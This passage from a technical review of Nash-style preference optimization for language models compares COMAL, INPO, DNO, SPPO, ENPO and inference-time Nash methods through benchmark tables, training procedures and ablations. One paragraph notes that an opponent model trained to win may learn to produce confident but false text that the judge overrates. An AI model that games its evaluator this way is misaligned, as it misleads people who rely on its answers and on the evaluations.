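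Iterative IPO, which carries out soft policy iteration here, moved away from the equilibrium and circled, and SPPO behaved almost identically. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer nearly every time, because each round's comparisons favored the response that beats the current answer and the next round moved to that response. INPO converged to the regularized equilibrium, where an opponent could still win more than half the time. Only COMAL reached the equilibrium of the original game. Its distance from equilibrium shrank by about ten orders of magnitude over several thousand iterations.

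The experiment confirms the theory under favorable conditions: three responses, accurate win rates and thousands of updates. It omits optimistic and extragradient methods, so it does not show that moving the reference is the best remedy.

### Tests on language models

In an early test in 2023, Munos and colleagues trained several models to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare these models with one another and with a model trained using a reward model. The test showed that Nash-MD can train a language model, but win rates between a few models do not show how close any of them is to an equilibrium.

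Zhou and colleagues trained EGPO and the competing methods for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data), then compared the resulting models in pairs using the experiment's true preference function. They report that EGPO outperformed the others.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Gemma-2B, a small model from 2024, using safety prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model beat the starting model in 51.8% of comparisons after one round, 69.9% after two and 79.5% after three; the rest were losses or ties. A version without self-play, trained on the same number of prompts, won only 30.1% and mostly tied. Keeping the reference policy fixed also gave worse results than replacing it periodically. These results support updating the opponent and the reference, but a higher win rate against the starting model is not evidence of convergence.

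The COMAL experiments are larger. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds on 64,000 prompts, split into six parts, with one part used per round. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Iterative IPO replaced its reference policy every round, COMAL every six rounds, and INPO never. The table shows how often COMAL's final model won under the preference function used in training.

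| Opponent | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| IPO | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |

With Llama, COMAL's advantage over INPO comes partly from its regularization schedule, not only from moving the reference. INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated after six rounds with weak regularization, so the comparison used their best earlier versions. COMAL raised the regularization strength fiftyfold after six rounds, which let it keep training. COMAL also won 86.1% of comparisons against an INPO model trained with strong regularization from the start, but no competitor used COMAL's schedule. The Qwen runs better isolate the effect of moving the reference because all three methods used the same regularization throughout. COMAL's lead there was smaller but still clear.

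Preference cycles cannot explain the lead. The judge was an equal-weight average of two Bradley–Terry reward models, meant to imitate disagreement among annotators. Although Liu and colleagues show that a 60–40 mixture of two such models can produce a cycle, an equal mixture cannot. Because σ(z) is symmetric around one half, one response beats another exactly when the sum of its two scores is higher. The responses to each prompt can therefore be ranked from best to worst, and the equilibrium is to give the best one.

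The settings are also far from those in the convergence theorem. For Qwen, η was 0.002 and τ was a third of that. The theorem would require an η of about 750, which would make updates roughly 375,000 times gentler. Replacing the reference occasionally is plausibly a good compromise between never replacing it, which holds the policy back, and replacing it every round, which can make training unstable. This finding is useful, but it is more about training stability than about equilibria.

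COMAL's lead also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, COMAL's Qwen model scored 42.2% and iterative IPO's 42.9%. In the preprint of *COMAL* (2024), Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds. COMAL's best version won only 51.3% of comparisons with INPO's, which is within one standard error of a tie on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

### Finding the equilibrium when the answer is written

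Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the model's weights unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. Their Best-of-Nash method samples N responses from the model and has a preference model compare every pair. A linear program then uses these comparisons to find the game's equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over the responses, and the method samples its answer from that distribution. With 64 responses, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

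Their second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic updates and returns the average of all the policies. Averaging is easy here because each policy is a list of N probabilities. The method needs as many judge calls as Best-of-Nash but less computation afterwards.

The accuracy of both methods depends on ε, the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs of the language model's own responses, and on the coverage C, which is one divided by the probability of the language model's least likely response. Hosseini and colleagues measure accuracy by the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability in this game. They prove that the gap is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash if N is at least 4C log(2/ε), and at most 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent after enough updates. They also construct cases in which no method can guarantee a gap below about 0.35εC.

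These bounds are tight in the worst case, but we can learn little from them about real text. With ε = 0.01 and N = 64, the first theorem applies only if C is at most 3, which limits the model to three possible responses. The same analysis suggests that general preferences are harder to handle than scores. For reward models, the best achievable error grows with the square root of coverage, and only the comparison policy's coverage matters.

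Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned on demonstrations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared its responses with the datasets' reference answers, and draws counted as half a win.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 23.9% | 44.1% | 62.9% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 46.7% | 67.8% | 73.1% |
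| Best-of-Nash | 48.8% | 68.8% | 73.5% |

On TLDR, both methods matched a version of the model trained with DPO. Each figure has a standard error of up to five points, so the differences between the two methods mean little. The gains show that choosing among 64 responses helps, but a win rate against one fixed answer does not show whether the chosen mixture is hard to beat. Neither method can produce a good response that the model never samples.

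### How could exploitability be measured?

Exploitability is easy to calculate when there are only three possible responses, but for a full-size model it requires finding the best counter-policy over all possible texts. The language-model tests above give only win rates against particular opponents, which set a lower bound on exploitability. Since COMAL's Llama model beat INPO's 64.2% of the time, INPO's exploitability under that judge was at least 0.14 on the test prompts. For DPO it was at least 0.29. COMAL beat every opponent in the comparison, but its own exploitability is unknown because a stronger opponent might exist.

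A more demanding test would train that opponent. A developer could freeze the finished model and train a second copy to beat it, using ordinary reinforcement learning with the win rate as the reward. The second copy's win rate on new prompts, minus one half, would be a lower bound on exploitability. This takes about as much compute as another training run, and a low result could mean either that the model is hard to beat or that the opponent was poorly trained. Training several opponents with different starting points and regularization strengths would make a low result more convincing.

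Searching among sampled responses takes less compute. For each prompt, the developer collects candidates from several models and finds the one that wins most often against the frozen policy's responses. The developer must then compare that candidate with fresh responses from the policy, because it may have won the search by luck. Suppose 64 candidates are exactly as good as the policy, and each is compared with five of its responses. The chance that at least one candidate wins all five comparisons is 87%, and that result would look like the maximum exploitability of 0.5. With one fresh comparison on each of 625 prompts, the standard error of the average win rate would be about two percentage points.

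In the regularized game, a developer can also check for convergence without an opponent. At the equilibrium, log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − P(y ≻ π)/τ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the developer can estimate it for a few responses and see how much it varies. Large variation shows that training has not converged, but small variation is evidence of convergence only for the kinds of response sampled.

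All of these tests measure exploitability under a particular judge. An opponent trained to win may learn to produce text that the judge overrates, such as confident but false answers. People would then need to read the winning responses to tell whether the opponent exploited a weakness in the policy or in the judge.

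## How is a round of training run in practice?

A real training round has only a few sampled responses per prompt and a judge's assessment of them. DNO is a useful example of working within these limits because two teams have described their procedures in detail. Rosset and colleagues published the practical version, DNO-Prct. Tsai and colleagues rebuilt it from that description and ran it in 2024 on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. In their main runs, GPT-4o rated the responses and wrote the gold responses, as GPT-4-Turbo had in the original.

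A round has seven steps:

1. Take the round's share of the prompts.
2. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Add a gold response from the stronger teacher model.
4. Have the judge rate all six responses together on a scale from 0 to 6.
5. Form pairs in which the preferred response scores at least 5 and the other scores at least 2 points less.
6. Mix in up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before it.
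7. Train on the pairs once with the DPO loss, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference.

After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best on held-out prompts.

### Prompts, samples and gold responses

Both teams took their prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, and split them into three non-overlapping parts. Each round uses about 20,000 new prompts, which limits overfitting. Splitting also keeps the total amount of sampling and rating the same however many rounds there are, because each prompt needs only one set of samples and one rating. Using all the prompts in every round would triple the data to generate and rate.

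Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the number of samples in each, although they did not test this thoroughly. More rounds also carry a risk, because a problem with one round's ratings carries over to every later policy and can only be fixed by going back to the round where it began.

Both teams sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If the policy gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, sampling at this temperature picks the first 88% of the time. They also set the top-p parameter to 0.95, which rules out the least likely tokens at each step. These settings reduce garbled text, but the training loss uses the policy's unmodified probabilities. The responses are therefore not quite the random sample from π_t that the self-play reward assumes.

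Some responses are garbled. Rosset and colleagues automatically treat responses with many repeated phrases as losing, which teaches the policy to avoid such text. Tsai and colleagues remove responses containing certain degenerate character strings before the rating step, so the policy learns nothing from them.

The gold response matters most at the start, when the policy rarely writes a response good enough to be the preferred one in a pair. In Rosset and colleagues' first round, the policy's responses scored 3.46 on average and the gold responses 4.99. The gold response was preferred in about half of the 60,800 new pairs. By the third round this share had fallen to 14%, and in 32,400 of the 50,400 new pairs one of the policy's responses beat the gold response.

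### Rating six responses at once

The rubric awards up to six points. A response earns the first for being recognizable as an answer, the second for relevance, the third for covering a substantial part of the question, and the fourth for answering nearly all of it correctly. The fifth requires a complete, succinct answer without errors, and the sixth requires an expert answer with nothing unnecessary.

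The judge sees all six responses in one query. Comparing every pair separately would take 15 queries per prompt, or 30 if each pair were shown in both orders. For all of UltraFeedback, that would be about 960,000 or 1.9 million queries instead of 64,000.

Rosset and colleagues asked the judge to justify each score in up to 100 words. Tsai and colleagues asked only for the scores, which makes the replies much shorter but prevents the judge from working through a response before scoring it. They discarded GPT-4o's replies that had too few scores or numbered them inconsistently, so those prompts produced no pairs. They also always placed the gold response last, so any bias for or against the last position affects the gold response every time. Shuffling the order would spread that bias over all six responses.

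A response's score may also depend on the other responses in the same query. Over Rosset and colleagues' three rounds, the average score of the gold responses fell from 4.99 to 4.59, although the same unchanged model wrote them all. Each round used different prompts, so the later prompts may have been harder. But if the judge marked the gold responses down because the policy's responses had improved, a score of 5 was harder to earn in the third round than in the first.

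### One prompt, six ratings

Suppose the prompt is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and the judge gives the ratings below. The last column shows each response's estimated self-play reward, which is the share of the other five responses it outscores, counting a tie as half.

| Response | Content | Rating | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, complete and brief | 6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Correct and complete, slightly long | 5 | 0.7 |
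| 3 | Correct, but leaves out red leaves | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Explains only half of the process | 3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Mostly about which trees lose their leaves | 2 | 0.0 |
| Gold | Correct and complete, slightly long | 5 | 0.7 |

Only the gold response and responses 1 and 2 score at least 5, so only they can win a pair. This threshold keeps the policy from learning to imitate the better of two poor answers.

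The two-point margin has an exception. Rosset and colleagues note that the gold responses rarely scored below 5, and a response that scores 5 cannot lose by two points when the maximum is 6. They therefore lower the margin to one point whenever the preferred response comes from the policy. Tsai and colleagues lower it only when the policy's response beats the gold response, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own writing highly. The two rules give these pairs:

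| Preferred | Rejected | Rating gap | Original | Re-implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Gold | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gold | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gold | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The original rule produces ten pairs and the re-implementation produces eight. The original rule treats responses with the same score differently depending on who wrote them. Response 2 and the gold response have the same score, but only response 2 beats response 3.

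Simpler rules would produce different data. SPIN would skip the rating and treat the gold response as preferred to all five others, including response 1, which the judge rated higher. Both teams tested a restrictive variant that keeps only the pairs the gold response wins, which leaves two pairs here. SPPO and COMAL train on the best and worst responses, so they would use only the pair of responses 1 and 5.

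DNO-Prct gives some prompts much more influence than others. Under Tsai and colleagues' rule, one prompt can yield up to 11 pairs, though the average in the first Mistral round was three. A prompt yields no pairs if every response scores below 5, and few or none if all six responses are good. Training therefore concentrates on prompts of intermediate difficulty, where the responses differ clearly in quality.

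### What the labels leave out

In theory, the DNO loss gives the better response a weight of σ(d\*), where d\* is the difference between the two self-play rewards. With the shares in the first table, the weight is 0.73 for response 1 over response 5, 0.62 for response 2 over response 4 and 0.57 for response 1 over the gold response. The maximum weight is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, whereas the DPO loss gives the better response a weight of 1 in every pair.

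Rosset and colleagues justify these one-sided labels by multiplying the rewards and η by the same constant. With a constant of 9.2, the three weights become 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.94. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the pairs that enter under the relaxed margin.

A wide gap in ratings also does not guarantee a wide gap in win rates. If the six ratings are 6, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, the best response outscores all the others and the worst outscores none, so a 2-point gap in ratings corresponds to a gap of 1 in win rates. If the ratings are 6, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the top two responses also differ by 2 points, but their win rates are 1 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2.

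The shares only roughly approximate win rates, because a one-point lead counts as a full win whether 55% or 95% of people would agree with it. Tsai and colleagues call the margin filter a modeling approximation and have not measured how well it works.

### Pairs from earlier rounds

Mixing in old pairs, which Tsai and colleagues call look-back, is meant to stop the policy from returning to behavior that earlier rounds discouraged. The share of old pairs can become large because the number of new pairs tends to fall as the policy improves. In Tsai and colleagues' work with Mistral, three rounds produced 63,978, 50,911 and 27,261 new pairs. They add up to 30% of the previous round's whole training set, including the old pairs already in it, and up to 15% of the set before that. The third round could therefore contain about 30,600 old pairs, more than half of its data.

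Neither team rates the old pairs again. In theory, a response's reward is its win rate against the current policy, so the better of two old responses can become the worse one as the policy changes. This happened in the three-response cycle, where A had the highest reward in the first round and C in the second. Updating the labels would take more queries, because the old responses would have to be compared with new ones.

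### The update and the checkpoint

The policy and the reference are identical at the start of training, so, as Tsai and colleagues point out, every pair has the same weight in the first update, whatever its ratings. Response 1's four-point lead over response 5 counts no more than its one-point lead over the gold response. Later, a pair's weight depends on how clearly the policy already favors the preferred response, but still not on the ratings.

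Because the reference becomes the latest policy each round, the penalty limits how far the policy moves within a round but not over the whole run. Online DPO (Guo et al., 2024) keeps the reference fixed. It also samples only two responses per prompt, so each prompt gives one pair.

Tsai and colleagues saved memory by training only adapters, small sets of weights added to the network, which they merged into the model after each round. Switching the adapters off during training gives the reference policy, so the GPUs don't have to hold a second copy of the model. They tried two learning rates at the start of each experiment, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the resulting win rates against an older GPT-4 differed by 5 to 10 points. A comparison between two training methods therefore means little unless both learning rates are well tuned.

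The training responses also become outdated within a round. With 32 pairs per update, the first Mistral round had about 2,000 updates, so by the end the policy was learning from responses it might no longer generate.

The convergence guarantee covers the average of all the policies, not the one the developer keeps, and Tsai and colleagues did not evaluate that average. The developer should use different prompts for selecting a policy and for measuring its reported score, because choosing the policy with the highest score biases that score upward. For example, if three equally good policies have scores with independent standard errors of 1.8 points, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

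### Software and cost

Both teams trained with TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face that includes the DPO loss. Tsai and colleagues generated the responses with vLLM, another open-source library. They found no public implementation of DNO-Prct. A developer using TRL mainly has to add the sampling, rating and pair selection, and Tsai and colleagues provide pseudo-code, the rating prompt and the settings for these steps.

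Their three rounds on UltraFeedback used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, about half for gold responses and half for ratings. The whole run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. In each round, sampling took three to four hours, rating about two hours with parallel queries, and training six to eight hours.

Rosset and colleagues' largest run used about 600,000 prompts over six rounds. Each round cost about $34,000 for ratings and $6,000 for sampling, or about $240,000 for all six, excluding training and gold responses. Each rating query cost about 34 cents and returned about 600 tokens, probably mostly justifications. Training was the cheapest step, taking 12 to 24 hours per round on 16 GPUs.

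### How often should the policy write new responses?

In fully online training, the policy generates new responses for every update. In semi-online training, it does so only after a fixed number of updates, so sampling and rating can run in larger batches. Lanchantin and colleagues found in 2025 that the two perform about equally well and that both do far better than offline training.

Tsai and colleagues liken DNO-Prct's rounds to semi-online training. But a DNO-Prct round can last 2,000 updates, and Lanchantin and colleagues tested much shorter intervals, so their findings do not show that such long intervals work equally well.

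A developer could shorten the interval by splitting the prompts into smaller rounds, though neither team tried this. With three pairs per prompt and 32 pairs per update, a round of 1,000 prompts would last about 94 updates. UltraFeedback would then provide 64 rounds instead of three, with no extra sampling or rating. However, moving the reference 64 times would let the policy drift more easily, and each short round would approximate the exact update less closely.

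### Finding responses that the policy rarely writes

Frequent sampling does not help if the policy almost never writes the best kind of answer. If it writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts, five samples per prompt will include one for only 0.5% of prompts. A gold response can provide one, but only if a stronger model is available.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious the problem can be in the regularized game. The equilibrium multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(win rate/τ), so when τ is small, a response that the reference policy almost never writes can dominate the equilibrium. The paper constructs a game in which INPO, which samples only from its current policy, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/τ. By the paper's bound, at τ = 0.01 INPO has at most a 5% chance of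 getting close to the equilibrium with fewer than about 900 million samples. This is a worst case, and at τ = 0.1 the same bound sets no minimum number of samples.

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) changes which responses the judge compares. One response in each new pair comes from an earlier version of the policy and the other from a separate explorer policy. To choose the explorer, ENPO searches for a policy that closely matches the current one on the pairs collected so far but differs greatly on other responses. The explorer then writes responses of that other kind. For example, if all the collected responses are in prose, two policies could match on them and still differ greatly in how often they answer in verse, so the explorer would write verse.

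In every round, ENPO also compares all the collected responses with new ones from the current policy. This keeps the collected responses' estimated rewards up to date, unlike the labels of look-back pairs. An extra loss term steadies the updates because it helps keep the policy's recent responses likely.

Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ. But the number of comparisons per round grows with the cube of the round number and reaches about a million in round 100. Choosing the explorer also requires a search over policies that is impractical for a language model.

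A practical version, Direct ENPO, replaces this search with an approximation that takes less compute. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each and repeated every experiment three times. Direct ENPO used one pair per prompt, while INPO sampled eight responses and kept the 70% of candidate pairs with the widest margins. The table shows the average length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The starting model scored 28.6%.

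| η | INPO | Direct ENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 0.00375 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 0.001875 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 0.0009375 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

A smaller η means larger steps. With the smallest steps, Direct ENPO did no better than INPO, and the best results of the two methods differ by only 2.1 points. Direct ENPO's clearest advantage is that it still worked with large steps, which left INPO worse than the starting model.

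Either ENPO's extra loss term or its explorer could explain this. The extra term should stabilize large steps, but the team also lowered τ in the last two settings, where the theory predicts that exploration matters more. Training with the extra term but without the explorer would show how much the explorer's choice of pairs contributes.

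## How large are the measured gains, and where do they come from?

Most of the evidence that these methods improve a language model comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo is usually both the judge and the opponent. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. The length-controlled (LC) win rate is a regression estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

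The gains are large on both measures. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest rise in LC win rate, from 16.0% to 42.6% with INPO. The table also includes results for DNO (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) and SPPO (Wu and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | Starting model | Judge in training | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, six rounds, 600,000 prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | 10.8% → 33.1% | 7.0% → 34.4% |
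| DNO, three rounds, 60,000 prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | 10.8% → 22.6% | 7.0% → 25.0% |
| SPPO, three rounds | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM (0.4B) | 17.1% → 28.5% | 14.7% → 31.0% |
| SPPO, three rounds | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4B) | 22.9% → 38.8% | 22.6% → 39.9% |
| INPO, three rounds | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Preference model (8B) | 16.0% → 42.6% | – |

DNO raised Orca-2.5's raw win rate by 27.4 points and its length-controlled (LC) win rate by 22.3 points. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but this compares the raw win rate at the start with the LC win rate at the end. Part of the LC gain was available without any comparisons, since two more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning raised the LC win rate from 10.8% to 15.9%.

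### An independent test of DNO

Tsai and colleagues published the results of their 2024 runs in 2026. GPT-4o was the teacher and rater in training, judged the finished models, and was also one of the two benchmark opponents. The other opponent was GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4. This setup differs from the one used for the first table, so the win rates below are not comparable with those in that table. Length is the average number of characters per answer.

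| Model | LC vs GPT-4o | Raw vs GPT-4o | LC vs GPT-4-0613 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| DNO, one round | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| DNO, three rounds, rated by Llama 3.1 70B | 40.1% | 47.5% | 58.9% | 3,185 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 66.4% | 2,173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for comparison | 41.4% | 39.9% | 55.2% | 1,873 |
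| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| DNO, one round | 9.9% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| DNO, three rounds | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 7,506 |
| DNO, three rounds, rated by Mistral Large 2 | 16.3% | 17.8% | 38.7% | 7,699 |
| Offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 23.3% | 1,465 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, for comparison | 23.1% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 1,464 |

DNO's gains carry over to two other starting models, Llama and Mistral. Against GPT-4o, the length-controlled (LC) win rate rose by 13.6 points for Llama and 11.7 points for Mistral, and more than half of Llama's gain came in the first round. The final Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, which is not a statistically significant difference. An 8-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to have become as capable as GPT-4o, its teacher, so the result is also a reason to examine the benchmark closely.

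The trained Llama model also scored above Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large. Tsai and colleagues caution that outscoring a larger model does not require a better algorithm. SimPO, an offline method that involves no game, brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an LC win rate of 44.7% on the public leaderboard, compared with 34.4% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SPPO reached 38.8% from the same 8B model.

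The ratings can also come from open-weight models. With these raters, the Llama run kept 62% of its LC gain against GPT-4o and the Mistral run kept 82%. Against GPT-4-0613, Llama kept 45% and Mistral kept all of it. In raw win rate against GPT-4o, both runs kept about 94%. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs, so the results do not show that the whole procedure works without GPT-4o. Where GPT-4o's ratings led to larger gains, they may have been more accurate, or they may only have matched the preferences of the benchmark judge, which was also GPT-4o.

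### Which parts of the procedure matter?

To find out, Tsai and colleagues changed one part of DNO at a time, again with Llama 3.1 8B and three rounds. The win rates are against GPT-4o.

| Version | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five samples per prompt | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Gold response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
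| Only pairs that the gold response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| One sample per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |
| Three samples per prompt | 46.0% | 41.4% | 2,700 |
| Seven samples per prompt | 44.2% | 38.8% | 3,116 |
| Full procedure after extra fine-tuning | 44.9% | 45.1% | 4,342 |
| The same without look-back | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Removing the gold responses, restricting the pairs or dropping look-back (the reuse of pairs from earlier rounds) lowers the length-controlled (LC) win rate by 6 to 10 points, while changing the number of samples has almost no effect. Tsai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the gold responses and look-back, and letting the policy's own response win a pair when the judge rates it higher.

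The raw win rates give much weaker support. Apart from one run at 45.1%, they are all between 38.6% and 42.0%, and each has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Against GPT-4-0613, three of the four restricted versions had a higher raw win rate than the full procedure.

The run with three samples and the run without gold responses differ by only half a point in raw win rate and 52 characters in average length, but by 9 points in LC win rate. This can happen if the model trained without gold responses wins mainly on prompts where its answer is longer than GPT-4o's, while the other model wins regardless of length. If so, gold responses bring a real improvement, but it appears only after a regression adjustment that Tsai and colleagues have not validated for answers this long.

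The evidence for look-back is somewhat stronger. The version without it started from a model with extra fine-tuning, so the fair comparison is with the full procedure started from that same model. In that comparison, removing look-back lowered all four win rates, though the declines in the two raw win rates, 3.5 and 1.9 points, could be due to chance.

Tsai and colleagues used separate scripts to test different rating margins, meaning the minimum rating gap between the two responses in a pair. A one-point margin produced 148,764 pairs and an LC win rate of 36.6%. A five-point margin left only 1,815 pairs, yet the win rate was 38.1%. A three-point margin did best, at 39.0%. Rosset and colleagues had also found that a margin helps. In one epoch of offline DPO, training on the 42,000 pairs with a clear gap gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, against 9.6% for all 63,000 pairs. Neither result suggests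 that more pairs are better. If fewer than 2,000 pairs can produce most of the gain, training is probably changing how the model presents what it already knows.

Another problem is that supposedly equivalent runs gave different results. With a margin of two, the separate scripts gave an LC win rate of 37.7%, compared with 43.9% for the full procedure in the table. The main run with five samples reached 45.3%, and its raw win rate was 6.5 points above the full procedure's. Differences in implementation can evidently matter as much as the parts being tested. Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once, so nobody can separate these effects from chance.

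### What does the game contribute?

Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that practical DNO is, by design, an iterative version of DPO, so its success cannot show that a Nash method is better than iterative DPO. The experiments can still show what the teacher, the judge and the fresh samples contribute. The smaller DNO run is useful for this because the team trained several alternatives from the same model and prompts. The last column gives MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4 assigns on a scale of 1 to 10 to answers to 80 two-turn questions.

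| Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Orca-2.5) | 10.8% | 7.0% | 6.88 |
| Imitating GPT-4-Turbo's answers | 11.6% | 8.0% | 6.92 |
| SPIN (gold response always wins) | 16.2% | 16.1% | 7.55 |
| Offline DPO | 19.5% | 18.2% | 7.38 |
| DNO, only pairs that the gold response wins | 21.6% | 19.2% | 7.46 |
| All of DNO's pairs in one shuffled set | 18.6% | 18.3% | 7.70 |
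| DNO, three rounds | 22.6% | 25.0% | 7.48 |

Imitating the teacher's answers adds less than one point, so access to good answers does not explain the gain. Most of the gain comes from training on the difference between a better and a worse answer. Offline DPO, which does not sample from the policy, by itself accounts for about three quarters of DNO's LC gain and 62% of its raw gain.

The shuffled set tests whether the order of training matters. Rosset and colleagues mixed the pairs from all three rounds and trained the original model on them for one epoch. The LC win rate was 4 points lower than with DNO and the raw win rate 6.7 points lower, although the pairs were the same. Training on each batch soon after it is generated, and updating the reference policy between rounds, therefore seems to help. On MT-Bench, however, the shuffled version has the highest score in the table. Rosset and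 colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts.

Tsai and colleagues' runs raise a more basic doubt about whether the gains come from self-play. In the run with one sample per prompt, all 6,733 pairs compared the policy's answer with one from a teacher, GPT-4o. The LC win rate was 44.9%, slightly higher than that of the full procedure. In the run without gold responses, every pair came from self-play, and the LC win rate was 37.0%. The two runs had about the same raw win rate. In this setting, comparisons with a teacher worked at least as well as self-play.

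The score of 37.0% is also what offline DPO achieved, which could suggest that self-play alone adds nothing to training on a fixed dataset. But the two runs had different data and training budgets. Offline DPO learned from the answers of models from 2023 or earlier, while DNO learned from a newer model's ratings of fresh answers. Tsai and colleagues name two missing controls:

- Offline DPO with the same training budget as the run without gold responses would show whether the equal scores are a coincidence of budget.
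- Offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same starting model and number of updates, would show whether repeated sampling adds anything to one round of teacher-rated data.

They also did not fine-tune Llama directly on GPT-4o's answers, although they note that Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that imitating GPT-4's answers outperformed the AI-feedback methods in that study. Rosset and colleagues found the opposite with Orca-2.5, so the result may depend on the starting model.

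### Comparisons with iterative DPO

INPO differs more from iterative DPO than DNO does, because it uses a squared loss and pulls the policy towards a fixed reference. Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with iterative DPO from the same starting model. They also varied the judge, using a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model that takes both answers as input. Only the preference model can produce cyclic preferences. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical problems.

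| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| INPO without the pull to the reference | Reward model | 35.4% | 33.6% | 8.10 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO without the pull to the reference | Preference model | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |
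| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

INPO leads iterative DPO on AlpacaEval by 14.1 points with the preference model and by 9.3 points with the reward model. Preferences from a reward model are always transitive, so about two thirds of the 14.1-point lead does not come from handling intransitive preferences.

The remaining third may not either. Zhang and colleagues take the better results with the preference model as evidence for moving beyond Bradley–Terry, but they also note that preference models have been more accurate than reward models on a standard test, which would help any method. Changing the judge raised iterative DPO's Arena-Hard score by 5.4 points and INPO's by only 3.1. INPO also trains on one pair per prompt, the winner and loser of a small tournament among eight answers, so the prompt's training data would not show a cycle among those answers.

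In theory, INPO's last policy converges because training pulls it toward the reference policy. Removing this pull lowers AlpacaEval scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points. The resulting method is iterative IPO, which still beats iterative DPO by 7 to 13 points. The squared loss is a likely reason, because it is lowest at a limited gap between two answers, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

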